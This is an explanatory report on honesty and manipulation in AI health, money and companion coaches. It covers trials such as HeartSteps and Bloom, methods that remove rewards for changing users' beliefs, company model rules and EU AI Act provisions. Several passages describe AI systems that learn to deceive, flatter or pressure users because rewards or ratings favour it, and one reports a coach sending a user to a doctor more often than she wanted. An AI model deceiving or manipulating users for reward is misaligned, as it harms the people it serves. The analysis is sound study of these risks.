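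A learning algorithm sets the chance that a user gets a suggestion. Each night, it checks how many steps she took in the half hour after earlier suggestions. If she tends to respond on weekend mornings, she becomes more likely to get a suggestion then. If she ignores suggestions at work, she gets fewer there.

The app's algorithm can't send a user a message saying that her heart is stronger than it was last month unless somebody has written that message. It also has little chance to learn what makes her feel guilty. Some of the morning messages are about the gains from being active and others are about avoiding harm, but the app chooses between these framings at random, with fixed odds, so it never learns which one moves a particular user most.

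HeartSteps also limits how often it interrupts people. It is designed to send an average of at most 2.5 messages a day telling them to get up and move, and it doesn't send a walking suggestion to someone who has taken more than 250 steps in the past hour.

The app handles discouragement by changing the goal instead of misreporting progress. Each week's goal is 20 minutes more activity than the user managed the week before, up to the recommended 150 minutes. If she was ill and managed only 10 minutes, her next goal is 30. She can see the new goal and change it, and the app can truthfully tell her when she is close to it.

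People also review the system between versions and make changes that the algorithm can't make itself. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the HeartSteps team has removed suggestions that didn't work, added sensors and changed the outcome the algorithm is designed to increase.

#### What approval doesn't prevent

A message that looks harmless in review can be false when a user receives it. Most reviewers would approve "You are nearly at your goal", but to keep it honest, the designer also has to specify when the software may send it, for instance only after the user has reached 90% of her goal.

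Approving messages does little to control their timing. HeartSteps learns when each person is most likely to respond, which makes it a hypernudge even if every message is true. This seems acceptable for someone who has asked for help walking more and chosen the times herself. The same algorithm would be much harder to defend if it learned when she was most likely to buy something.

Reviewers may also deliberately approve emotional pressure. Van Baal, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Testing behaviour change with an artificial intelligence chatbot*, gave a COVID-19 information chatbot a short wordless animation about a family painfully separated by the disease. People who saw it came to think getting tested was more important than people who saw no animation did, but it didn't significantly change how likely they said they were to get tested. This was a pilot with 59 people, only 25 of whom answered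 the question about their intentions, so it is weak evidence of how well such appeals work, though it does show that a message bank can contain them. Whether the animation was manipulative depends on whether the sadness it caused was a fair response to the facts.

### Coaches that write their own messages

A bank of prewritten messages can't answer a user who says that her knee hurts, it is raining and she has to collect her son at six. Bloom, an exercise app from Stanford University, uses a language model to answer users like her. The paper *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team tried to keep the model's conversations helpful and safe.

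Bloom's coach, Beebo, follows motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the coach draws out people's own reasons for changing instead of telling them what to do. For each reply, the language model (GPT-4o) first picks a strategy, such as asking an open question, reflecting back what the user said, or giving advice after asking permission, and then writes a reply that uses it. Other instructions guide the model through the topics of an established coaching programme, including the user's motives, obstacles and plan for the week.

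The method fits the definition of rational persuasion fairly well. If a user says she wants to keep up with her grandchildren, Beebo can remind her of her own reason. A coach could still abuse this by repeating that reason whenever she wants to rest, but Beebo's instructions discourage this. If she misses a walk, Beebo offers to shorten or move the next one.

#### Bloom's filters

Before a reply reaches the user, five filters check it for risks of injury, harm to body image, harm to mental health, negative motivation and inaccurate advice. The negative motivation filter covers replies that endorse guilt or low self-worth as a reason to exercise. If any filter flags a reply, the model rewrites it.

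Jörke and colleagues tested the filters on 100 examples from ten outside researchers. The filters caught 96% of the harmful replies, but the outside researchers had labelled 22% of the flagged replies safe. Jörke's team concluded that seven of the labels were wrong, and correcting them reduced the share of false alarms to about 10%. After rewriting, fewer than 1% of the harmful replies still counted as harmful. But the same filters made that judgement, so the figure excludes any harm they can't recognise.

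False alarms have a cost too. One user complained that whenever she mentioned feeling unwell, Beebo told her to see a doctor.

The test also gives little evidence about the kind of deception that a walking coach is most likely to practise. Each example consisted of a user's message and a reply, and a filter given only those can't check whether "You are nearly at your goal" is true without the step count. A designer could fix this problem with ordinary code that compares every number and claim of progress with the user's records. Slanted advice is harder to catch, and the chatbot that steered users away from booking got past a filter.

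Bloom's model works from written instructions. Nothing in the published design rewards it for steps, ratings or minutes, so it has no opportunity to learn to exaggerate to raise them. This may matter more than Bloom's filters. A company that later trained the model on its users' reactions would remove this protection, even if it kept the filters.

### What honest coaches achieve

Jörke and colleagues randomly assigned 54 people to use either Bloom or a similar app without the language model for four weeks. Both apps had weekly plans, reminders and a picture of a garden that grew as people exercised.

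| Outcome | Bloom | App without the language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Met the 150-minute guideline before the study | 31% | 41% |
| Met it during the study | 74% | 71% |
| Rise in belief that their activity was good for them (five-point scale) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Plans completed | 87% | 83% |
| Time spent in the app | 5.6 times as much | – |

Participants walked an average of 1,680 more steps a day than before the study. Bloom's users gained 692 fewer steps than users of the other app, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study was too small to detect a modest advantage for either app. It also had no group without an app, so some of the increase may have come from being paid, interviewed and watched.

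The coach seems to have changed people's attitudes more than their activity. One user came to see digging in the garden as exercise. Others said they felt less guilty about missed days. The researchers didn't test these differences for statistical significance, but they resemble the results of the short course that taught people to give themselves credit for everyday effort.

A company that judged Bloom by minutes spent in the app would call it a huge success, while one that judged it by users' steps would see no advantage over a much simpler app. From the same four weeks of data, the first company could decide to expand the chatbot and the second to drop it.

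#### A nutrition chatbot with weak results

*When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) tested a diet coach on 81 people for seven weeks. They all logged their meals, and a chatbot reported how they were doing. One group got fixed messages. For the second group, a language model reworded these messages for variety. The third group also got counselling from a model trained on supportive replies that nutrition experts had checked.

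The researchers found no consistent benefit for diet, mood or use of the chatbot. They made 18 comparisons between the groups on calories and five nutrients, and only one was statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one false positive in that many comparisons. People with the full chatbot used it on more days than those with fixed messages, but it also offered them counselling every Friday.

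In earlier tests, 20 people compared the fixed and reworded messages. They preferred the reworded version about 65% of the time and found it more natural 72% of the time. These preferences didn't lead to better diets, which is another reason not to reward a health coach for messages that people like.

This trial leaves open whether language models can help with diet. Li and colleagues used a small model, Llama 3 8B, and the counselling didn't use people's food diaries, so the advice was often generic. One user objected to a reply that described snacking as a way to fuel the body. The chatbot also had trouble with typos and dates. A newer model with access to the diary might do better, but finding out would require another trial.

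#### Small effects that fade

Approved messages also have modest effects. In the first HeartSteps trial, with 44 adults over six weeks, a walking suggestion added an average of 59 steps, or 24%, in the next half hour. The increase was 271 steps at the start of the trial, but it faded. *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity* reports that the effect of motivational texts also faded in a six-week study of students.

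Personalising messages doesn't always help. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) compared texts chosen by a learning algorithm, texts chosen without one, and simple requests to record one's mood. Depression symptoms among the 1,121 participants fell by 25% overall, with no statistically significant difference between the groups. People often sign up for such trials when they feel especially bad, so many would probably have improved anyway.

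An honest designer whose reminders add 59 steps, and fewer each month, has an obvious reason to try something stronger. One Bloom user asked for more pressure, complaining that Beebo accepted whatever she proposed and that a trainer worth paying would not.

But there is little evidence that lying would solve the problem. Step counts inflated by 40% didn't get people to walk more, and cyclists who knew that their rival was faster did about as well as those who didn't. Manipulation has a much clearer advantage when the goal is to keep people talking, as with the curiosity hooks, so the temptation is strongest for companies that measure success by use.

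### Rewarding later benefits

Designers can also change what the system learns from. A coaching app rewarded only for its user's steps in the next half hour doesn't account for the possibility that the user will tire of reminders. Rewarding it for how active the user is months later would be better, but one person provides too little data, too late, for the algorithm to learn much.

The HeartSteps team found a compromise for its second version. It used everyone's data from the first trial to estimate how each choice affects later activity, then added this estimate to the reward:

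reward = log(steps in the next 30 minutes) + estimated later value

If the first trial suggests that frequent reminders make people stop responding, the second term falls when the app sends too many. Gazi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may be wrong for new users, because users of the first version were healthy and users of the second had raised blood pressure. But using the estimate lets the algorithm learn from far fewer observations.

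This reward discourages the app from wearing people out. But a longer horizon doesn't discourage lies that users never discover, as the worked example of inflated feedback showed.

A designer could reward the system for users' wellbeing instead. Gazi and colleagues mention how people feel about physical activity as one possible reward. They also recommend drawing a causal diagram to find measurable short-term outcomes that probably lead to the long-term one. If enjoying a walk today makes someone more likely to be walking next year, the coach can learn from that enjoyment now.

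However, any such measure is another proxy, and the coach may find ways to raise it without helping her. Asking users how they feel just after a conversation would be especially risky, because people rate flattering chatbots highly. If someone other than the coach asked them weeks later, the coach would find it harder to influence their answers but would also have fewer results to learn from.

### Removing the reward for changing beliefs

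Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose keeping a system's main goal but removing the reward for reaching it in certain ways. They call part of a situation "delicate" if designers can't easily specify what they want it to be and a system could do harm by deliberately influencing it. Their examples include people's preferences and political beliefs.

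For the walking coach, the delicate part could be the user's belief about how far she has left to walk. A message can increase her steps by changing this belief or in another way, such as suggesting a pleasant route. Designers aim to reward the coach only for increases that don't come from changing the belief.

To do this, the designer picks a default action, such as showing the plain step count. The coach then scores each possible message by asking how much she would walk if she received it but still believed what she would have believed under the default. In simplified notation:

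score(a) = U(a, Z_ā) − U(ā, Z_ā)

Here a is the message, ā is the default action, U is the expected number of steps, and Z_ā is what she would believe after the default. The second term is the same for every message, so it doesn't affect the choice of message.

Suppose these are her expected steps for the rest of the evening. The numbers are invented.

| Message | Her belief afterwards | Expected steps | Expected steps with her belief held at the default |
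| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain count (the default) | 2,800 steps left | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| "You are nearly at your goal" | About 500 left | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| Plain count and a pleasant route | 2,800 left | 1,300 | 1,300 |

A coach that learns from ordinary step counts chooses the lie, which gets 1,600 steps. The lie works only by changing what she believes, so under the new score it has no advantage over the plain count, and the coach suggests the route instead.

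Farquhar and colleagues proved that, in their model, a system trained this way has no incentive to control the delicate part. A filter has to recognise each new lie, and the coach still gains from any lie it misses. This objective is a much stronger protection because the coach gains nothing from lying.

#### Problems with the method

The coach can't observe what the user would have believed if it had sent a different message, so it needs a model of how messages change beliefs and how beliefs change walking. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't establish such effects over more than one step. A company might estimate the effect of one message on one evening, but to estimate effects over months it would have to rely on assumptions about cause and effect. If those assumptions are wrong, the coach may again be rewarded for lying.

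The system can also change beliefs by accident. The objective no longer rewards misleading the user, but it does not penalise false messages sent for other reasons. The method is therefore safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do much harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare beliefs that resist such influence to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but survives clumsy handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly robust to accidental influence because most people hear from many sides. A user's belief about her step count is probably less robust, since she may have no other source.

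The method also fails to distinguish true beliefs from false ones. Suppose the coach tells the user that climbing the stairs at work counts as exercise, and this encourages her to do more. That message also works by changing what she believes, so the coach would get no reward for its effect if her beliefs about exercise counted as delicate. Making an accurate report the default would help with facts the designer has thought of in advance, but the objective still wouldn't reward the coach for finding other true and useful things to tell her.

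### Penalising changes in what people want

Another approach is to measure how much a system changes its users' preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied feeds that can make their users easier to please. If people who like angry videos watch more than other people do, a feed optimised for long-term viewing is rewarded for making more people like angry videos.

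The researchers first train a model on past viewing to predict how people's preferences would change under a new feed. They then compare this prediction with "safe" changes, such as how preferences would develop if the feed showed items at random. The distance between the two is:

D = Σ E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe]

In this formula, x_t describes the item the user picks at time t, u_t describes her preferences under the feed, and u_t^safe describes what her preferences would have been under the safe alternative. Multiplying an item by a set of preferences gives the value she would place on it. If she values an angry video at 8 now but would have valued it at 3 under the safe alternative, that choice adds 5 to the distance. The choice adds nothing if she would have valued the video at 8 anyway.

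In simulations, a feed that optimised long-term engagement scored 35% worse on the measure than one that optimised only for users' current tastes. The second feed scored 40% worse than one trained with a penalty for changing preferences, which still generated engagement. Because the users were simulated, the percentages don't predict what would happen on a real platform, but they suggest that optimising for the short term isn't enough to stop a feed from changing people's preferences.

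Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about methods like Farquhar's, which remove a system's incentive to influence people. A system without that incentive may still shift people's preferences in harmful ways as a side effect. Measuring preference shifts could reveal this, so the two methods could be used together.

A penalty for moving users away from their "natural" preferences is easier to apply to a feed than to a coach, whose users have asked it to change them. If a reluctant walker comes to love walking, the coach would be penalised for its success. Designers could count a growing taste for walking as a safe change, but then they have to decide which other changes to allow. A user could make part of that decision when she signs up, for instance by agreeing that the coach may try to make her enjoy exercise but not make her dissatisfied with her body. The penalty also covers only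 preferences, so it wouldn't detect a false step count that misled her without changing her tastes.

### Company rules on manipulation

Companies that make general chatbots also publish rules for how their models should behave, and they use those rules in training. The rules matter for behaviour-change apps because many run on these models.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets a stricter standard of honesty than most people follow. Claude shouldn't tell even white lies, such as saying you love a present you dislike. A fitness coach built on Claude therefore shouldn't exaggerate a user's progress to get them to take a walk, even if the walk would do them good. The rule covers only sincere statements, so Claude may still play a character if the user understands that it is doing so.

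Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows it to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, that is a warning sign of manipulation. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled to. Companies that build products on Claude may give it a persona and restrict its topics, but they may not use it to manipulate users against their interests, for example with false urgency.

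OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The February 2025 version told models not to flatter users or steer them towards an agenda of the model's own. It counted selective emphasis and leaving out relevant facts as steering, which covers much of the slanted advice that a check for false statements would miss.

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update about ten weeks after publishing the rule against flattery, which made the update an unplanned test of that version. There was no release test for sycophancy, so the rule did little to counter a training signal that rewarded flattery. One failure doesn't show that written rules are useless, and the rule may have made it easier to agree that the model was faulty. But people can't rely on a rule until it has a matching test.

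Instructions from an app's developer can override a model's honesty, as the UK AI Security Institute's tests of role-play instructions showed. A model also doesn't have access to information about everything the app does, so it may write an honest reply that the app then sends when the user is most likely to give in.

### Announcing the nudge

Anthropic's disclosure test raises the practical question of whether an influence still works once people know about it. If it does, designers have little excuse for hiding it.

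Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, tested whether defaults still influence people who are told about them. They used a hypothetical advance directive, a document that states what medical treatment someone wants if they become too ill to say. The form had one option already selected. The researchers told some people about the default before they filled in the form and others afterwards, with a chance to change their answers. The default still influenced both groups' choices.

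Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018), in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, tested a default contribution to climate protection. They told some people that the default might influence them, told others its purpose, and told a third group both. The default raised contributions, and none of the explanations significantly weakened its effect.

These results are encouraging for simple nudges. A coach could add a walk to the user's calendar and tell her it did so because people tend to keep appointments already there. She may well leave the walk in place, either because she wants to go or because deleting it takes effort.

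Some kinds of influence weaken when they are disclosed. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a chatbot's instructions, its effect on their opinions fell by half. Defaults hold up better, and one likely reason is that a default still saves effort after someone explains it, whereas an argument loses some of its force when people learn that the speaker was told to win. If a coach told people that it rounds up when it says "nearly", the word would lose almost all of its force.

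Neither nudge experiment tested a hypernudge that adjusts to each person over months. An explanation such as "We sent this at 6.52 because you usually give in after work" might make a user more aware of her habits, or make her uninstall the app. Either reaction would give the designer useful information.

### Testing before release

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model becomes dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google concluded that the model hadn't reached the threshold.

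That conclusion is consistent with the large effects of Gemini 3 Pro in the fund experiment, because a model can be far more persuasive than a set of cards without being able to cause a catastrophe. But a model may pass the test and still be unsafe as a money coach, because the threshold covers severe misuse and was not meant to certify that a product treats its users honestly.

In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks, saying it would address persuasion through its Model Spec and usage rules. Both approaches leave most everyday manipulation to the training and monitoring of individual products.

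Testing the model alone misses much of what the user experiences. Gabriel and colleagues call this an evaluation gap, because tests of a model don't show how an assistant will behave as part of a larger system of people and organisations. After the model has passed its tests, the app's maker may add a hidden sales goal, a persona, a reward for time spent in the app or a schedule of notifications.

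The HeartSteps team tested its whole product, starting with a trial in which no algorithm learned from users. The app sent suggestions at random, with a 60% chance at each decision point, and the researchers measured what people did next. In later versions, they let an algorithm adjust that probability but kept it above 0 and below 100%, so some suggestions remained random and the team could keep measuring their effects.

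Because of this randomness, users take a few fewer steps, since the app sometimes stays silent when a message would have helped. A company could use the same method to compare honest messages with more persuasive ones, tracking complaints, cancellations and later wellbeing as well as steps. Someone would still need to check whether the messages were true, because a randomised trial measures only their effects on people.

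## European Union rules on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, is legally binding, unlike a company's own honesty rules, which the company can drop when they start to cost it money. Article 5 bans several practices, and the first two concern manipulation. Point (a) bans AI systems that use certain techniques to distort anyone's behaviour, and point (b) bans systems that exploit particular groups of vulnerable people. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks either can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

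In February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets the bans. The announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), describes them as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the guidelines do bind the Commission unless it can justify departing from them. But national authorities are responsible for most enforcement, so a company that relies on one of the guidelines' examples could still lose in court.

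### What point (a) bans

Point (a) applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. A company sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
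4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act does not define subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. Under the guidelines, subliminal techniques use stimuli that people can't consciously notice, such as an image flashed too briefly to see or a very faint touch. The slow pulse of a calming wristband would count as subliminal only if the wearer didn't notice it. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, emotional weaknesses or a person's circumstances, and deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, so the law doesn't require manipulation to be hidden, although some philosophers do.

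Under the guidelines, a chatbot's accidental factual errors generally don't count as deceptive techniques if the company has warned users about them and taken precautions. This exception doesn't apply to systems used in sensitive areas such as health, including AI health coaches.

The distortion condition comes from consumer law, where an authority need only show that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision. Even accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a way that distorts the decision. But this test works poorly when a system misleads only a few people, such as a chatbot that learned to exploit the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it. The guidelines therefore let authorities consider the effect on particular individuals when the manipulation is personalised.

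**Impaired decision.** To make an informed decision, people need to understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system may be affecting their behaviour. An AI system that has only a minor influence on a decision doesn't break the ban.

Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities should consider how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, whether it builds up and whether it can be reversed. Bruises and temporary discomfort usually fall below the threshold.

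### Who gets extra protection

Point (b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It applies only when a system exploits that vulnerability, materially distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The system doesn't have to use a manipulative technique or impair their ability to make an informed decision, since they may already find it harder to recognise or resist exploitation.

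One example in the guidelines is a toy that offers children digital rewards for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. Another is an algorithm that advertises predatory financial products to people in poor areas. Temporary problems such as excessive debt can also count, so a chatbot that sells a payday loan by exploiting a user's desperation could be illegal under point (b).

Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability, because anyone can be lonely. Many adult users of companion apps therefore don't get the extra protection for vulnerable people, although point (a) can still apply to an app that exploits their loneliness.

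### Deception that nobody intended

Point (a) covers systems that have the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, although the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must have meant to manipulate people. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission's original proposal covered only systems with that objective, and that the final text added effects.

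The guidelines resolve the apparent conflict by focusing on what the system does, so the ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation. In their examples, which are close to the training experiments, a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training text or because those techniques earn better ratings from people. A developer who writes "You are nearly at your goal" knowing it is false can therefore break the same rule as one whose software learned to send it.

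Whether the ban applies depends largely on the developer's care rather than its intent. The ban doesn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the developer has taken appropriate precautions against serious harm. Authorities also consider whether the developer could reasonably have foreseen the harm. A company that trained an AI coach using step counts as the reward, and never checked whether its messages were true, would find it difficult to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, since researchers have repeatedly shown that such rewards can teach a system to deceive.

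The guidelines describe a wellbeing chatbot whose maker wants people to live healthily. The ban applies despite the maker's good intentions if the chatbot exploits users' weaknesses and gets them to exercise without rest or water, and someone could foreseeably have a heart attack as a result. The Court of Justice has not yet confirmed this reading, and a company could still argue that the word "purposefully" requires intent.

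The model's developer and the company that builds an app with it are both responsible for preventing manipulation. The developer should add safeguards against foreseeable manipulation, and the app's maker shouldn't bypass them. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. A company that tests guilt-inducing messages on its customers can't avoid the ban by calling the test research.

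### Companion apps and subliminal help to stop smoking

The guidelines describe two companion apps that differ mainly in the harm they cause. The first imitates human emotions and makes users dependent on it, which could lead to suicidal behaviour or violence. Point (a) of Article 5 is meant to prevent this kind of serious psychological harm. The second app also imitates a person and increases users' engagement, but it falls outside the ban because it doesn't use other manipulative practices in ways likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence.

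One example in the guidelines is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. Quitting may cause them stress and discomfort, but the guidelines conclude that the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm because these effects are temporary and outweighed by the health benefits. They add that there are "no hidden attempts to influence decision-making beyond promoting healthy habits", which implies that the attempt to promote healthy habits may itself be hidden.

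Article 5 thus requires outcome harm, not just process harm. The maker of an AI walking coach could use the smoking example to defend a well-meant lie, and would need to show only that the lie was unlikely to cause serious harm, not that it helped anyone.

The guidelines treat consent inconsistently. They allow subliminal techniques in medical treatment if the provider follows medical standards and gets the patient's explicit consent, and a similar example about language learning depends on transparency and free consent. The smoking example mentions neither. A stricter version would have required the chatbot to ask for consent first, a requirement an honest developer could easily have met.

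### A step count, a goodbye and a hidden fee

No court has decided cases like these, so the answers in the table are predictions.

| Condition | Coach inflates step counts by 40% | Companion replies to a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" | Money app's chatbot recommends a fund without mentioning its fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banned technique | Yes, false information | Probably, emotional pressure and a false claim of need | Yes, if the omission makes the answer misleading |
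| Material distortion of behaviour | Doubtful | Doubtful for one goodbye, more plausible over months | Likely, if the fee would have changed the user's choice |
| Impaired decision | Yes, if she relies on the count to decide how much to exercise | Possibly, if guilt or dependence overrides her wish to leave | Yes, because she can't compare the real costs |
| Significant harm | Unlikely for most users, possible for someone with heart disease | Unlikely for a few extra minutes, possible with serious dependence | Depends on how much she loses |
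| Probably banned | Only in unusual cases | Only as part of a more harmful pattern | Yes, if the loss is large |

The inflated step count is the clearest lie of the three, but it may be the hardest to ban. In the experiment with false step counts, inflating the count didn't significantly change how much people walked, which weakens the case that it distorts behaviour. An authority would have a better case if the company knew that patients were using the count to manage an illness.

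The case against the farewell reply would be stronger if the user were 13, because the guidelines specifically warn about human-like systems that encourage unhealthy attachment in children and manipulate how long they stay. In the farewell study, such replies kept adults in the conversation for less than a minute longer on average, so an authority would need evidence of their effects over months.

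Small fees can cause large losses. If someone invests €10,000 for 30 years in a fund that would grow by 5% a year without fees, she would end up with about €43,200. If a hidden annual fee reduces the growth to 3%, she gets about €24,300. The chatbot's omission has then cost her nearly €19,000, although she may not notice the difference in any single year. A hidden monthly charge of €2 would be just as deceptive, but probably not harmful enough to fall under Article 5.

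### Objections to the ban

Some critics think the ban sets the threshold for harm too high. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which a Sciences Po law clinic produced with the European consumer organisation BEUC, includes tests of Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI. It concludes that Article 5 has limited reach over companion apps, partly because the requirement of significant harm often excludes psychological harm.

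The guidelines explicitly include psychological harm, so the problem is proving that the harm is serious enough to meet the Act's threshold. Without that threshold, an ordinary emotional advertisement could expose a company to the Act's highest fines, which is why the Commission says the bans should be interpreted narrowly. Deception that causes less serious harm can still break the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a 2005 consumer law that has no such threshold. Splitting cases between the two laws is reasonable, provided that the consumer law is enforced.

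The second objection is that the key terms are vague. The Future of Privacy Forum calls parts of the test highly subjective, such as whether a technique influences how people form their values and opinions. One reply is that general terms can cover techniques nobody has thought of yet, and two decades of consumer law help to interpret those terms. But the guidelines' most extreme examples give little help to a developer deciding how strongly an AI coach may encourage its users, and rulings on ordinary products would be more useful.

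The rules are hardest to apply to harm that develops slowly. A user may become dependent on an AI companion over a year, through thousands of messages that each seem harmless. The guidelines recognise that psychological harm can accumulate, and authorities may act before it occurs if it is reasonably likely. Authorities still have to connect the harm to the technique the system used. Someone may use a companion heavily because she was already depressed, and the guidelines exclude harm from outside factors that the developer couldn't foresee or control. A company's records of usage and design tests would often be the best evidence.

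Existing categories may also fit these products poorly. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* argues that debates about "emotional AI" focus too much on systems that recognise emotions and too little on chatbots that imitate empathy. A companion chatbot can encourage dependence by expressing affection, without detecting how the user feels.

### Enforcement and the Replika fine

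As of early December 2026, no authority is publicly known to have fined or banned an AI health coach, money app or companion under Article 5's manipulation rules. EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities responsible for enforcement. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to these authorities, which can also investigate on their own initiative.

The best-known European penalty against a companion app was imposed under data protection law. In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Luka, the American company behind Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no effective age checks when the authority first intervened in February 2023. The Garante opened a separate investigation into how the company trained its model.

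The fine shows that European authorities can act against a foreign companion app, but the Garante did not rule that Replika had manipulated anyone. Data protection law could address manipulation more directly. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that this law requires companies to process personal data fairly, and that European data protection authorities consider some dark patterns and nudges a breach of this duty. These rules would not cover a company that exploits users' emotions without processing personal data, but a personalised coach can hardly avoid using such data.

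### The duty to disclose AI

Article 50 of the AI Act requires developers to design systems that interact with people so that users know they are dealing with AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The information must be clear and arrive no later than the first interaction. The duty does not apply if the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Breaking the duty can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

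Before the disclosure duty took effect, Hjerppe and Heino examined 12 chatbots on the websites of Finland's public health and social services and found that they didn't inform users clearly about the use of AI. These chatbots had little commercial reason to pose as humans, so the failures suggest that careless design is a problem as well as deliberate deception.

Telling people that they are talking to AI will do little for those who already know, as the test of labels with British adults showed. Researchers at TU Dresden (2025) argue that disclosure alone isn't enough to protect vulnerable people, and call for enforceable safety and monitoring standards. Article 50 also doesn't require disclosure that a chatbot is meant to sell something or keep the user talking.

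Telling users that they are talking to an AI doesn't exempt a company from Article 5. According to the guidelines, a chatbot could still deceive people and seriously distort their behaviour after such a notice. A companion chatbot that says on its first screen that it is an AI but later insists that it is human could therefore break the ban if it caused serious harm.

### Manipulation in the code for general-purpose models

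The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the AI Act's rules for models that can serve many purposes. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and lists four risks that signatories must always assess: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

The code defines this risk as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories have to test for the risk, decide whether it is acceptable, add safeguards and report their assessment to the EU's AI Office.

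Most deceptive AI coaches would fall below the threshold in the EU rules. Like Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation, it does not cover everyday deception, which is left to tests of the finished app.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, COM(2026) 1100, which would cover much more everyday manipulation. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every EU country. The proposal keeps the directive's bans on misleading and aggressive practices and adds rules on dark patterns, addictive design, personalisation and other digital practices.

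The Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions on it, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rules would apply 12 months after the final law enters into force, which the post describes as a short time for companies to redesign their websites and apps.

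#### Dark patterns

Article 10 of the proposal would ban companies from designing or operating online interfaces in ways likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act, an existing EU law, has a similar ban, but it applies only to online platforms and exempts practices covered by consumer or data protection law. The proposed ban would cover any business that deals with consumers through an online interface.

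A blacklist would ban some designs in all circumstances. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported that a draft listed ten. False claims that a product is almost sold out would be illegal, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). The Commission could add designs to the blacklist without a new law from Parliament and the Council, and could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

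The ban on dark patterns does not require significant harm, so it could cover the €2 fee that Article 5 of the AI Act would miss. It could also cover an app that presses users to stay when they say goodbye, if staying in the app counts as economic behaviour. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, which would help an authority argue that it does.

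The proposal also broadens the description of vulnerable consumers to include people whose misfortune or circumstances are serious enough to impair their judgement. A recent bereavement might qualify. But its rules on personalised advertising are narrower than the option preferred in the Commission's impact assessment. They cover minors and sensitive data, such as health data, but do not include a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities.

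#### A switch for addictive features

The proposal would let users turn off addictive features (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). This proposal and the recent KIDS Act proposal are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*).

A switch for turning off addictive features lets people who enjoy them keep them. But it helps only those who find it and decide to use it, and people tend to leave defaults alone. Keeping these features off until the user asks for them would probably protect more people. A switch is also easier to design for notifications or a prize draw than for the curiosity hooks in a chatbot's conversation.

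#### Chatbots and AI agents

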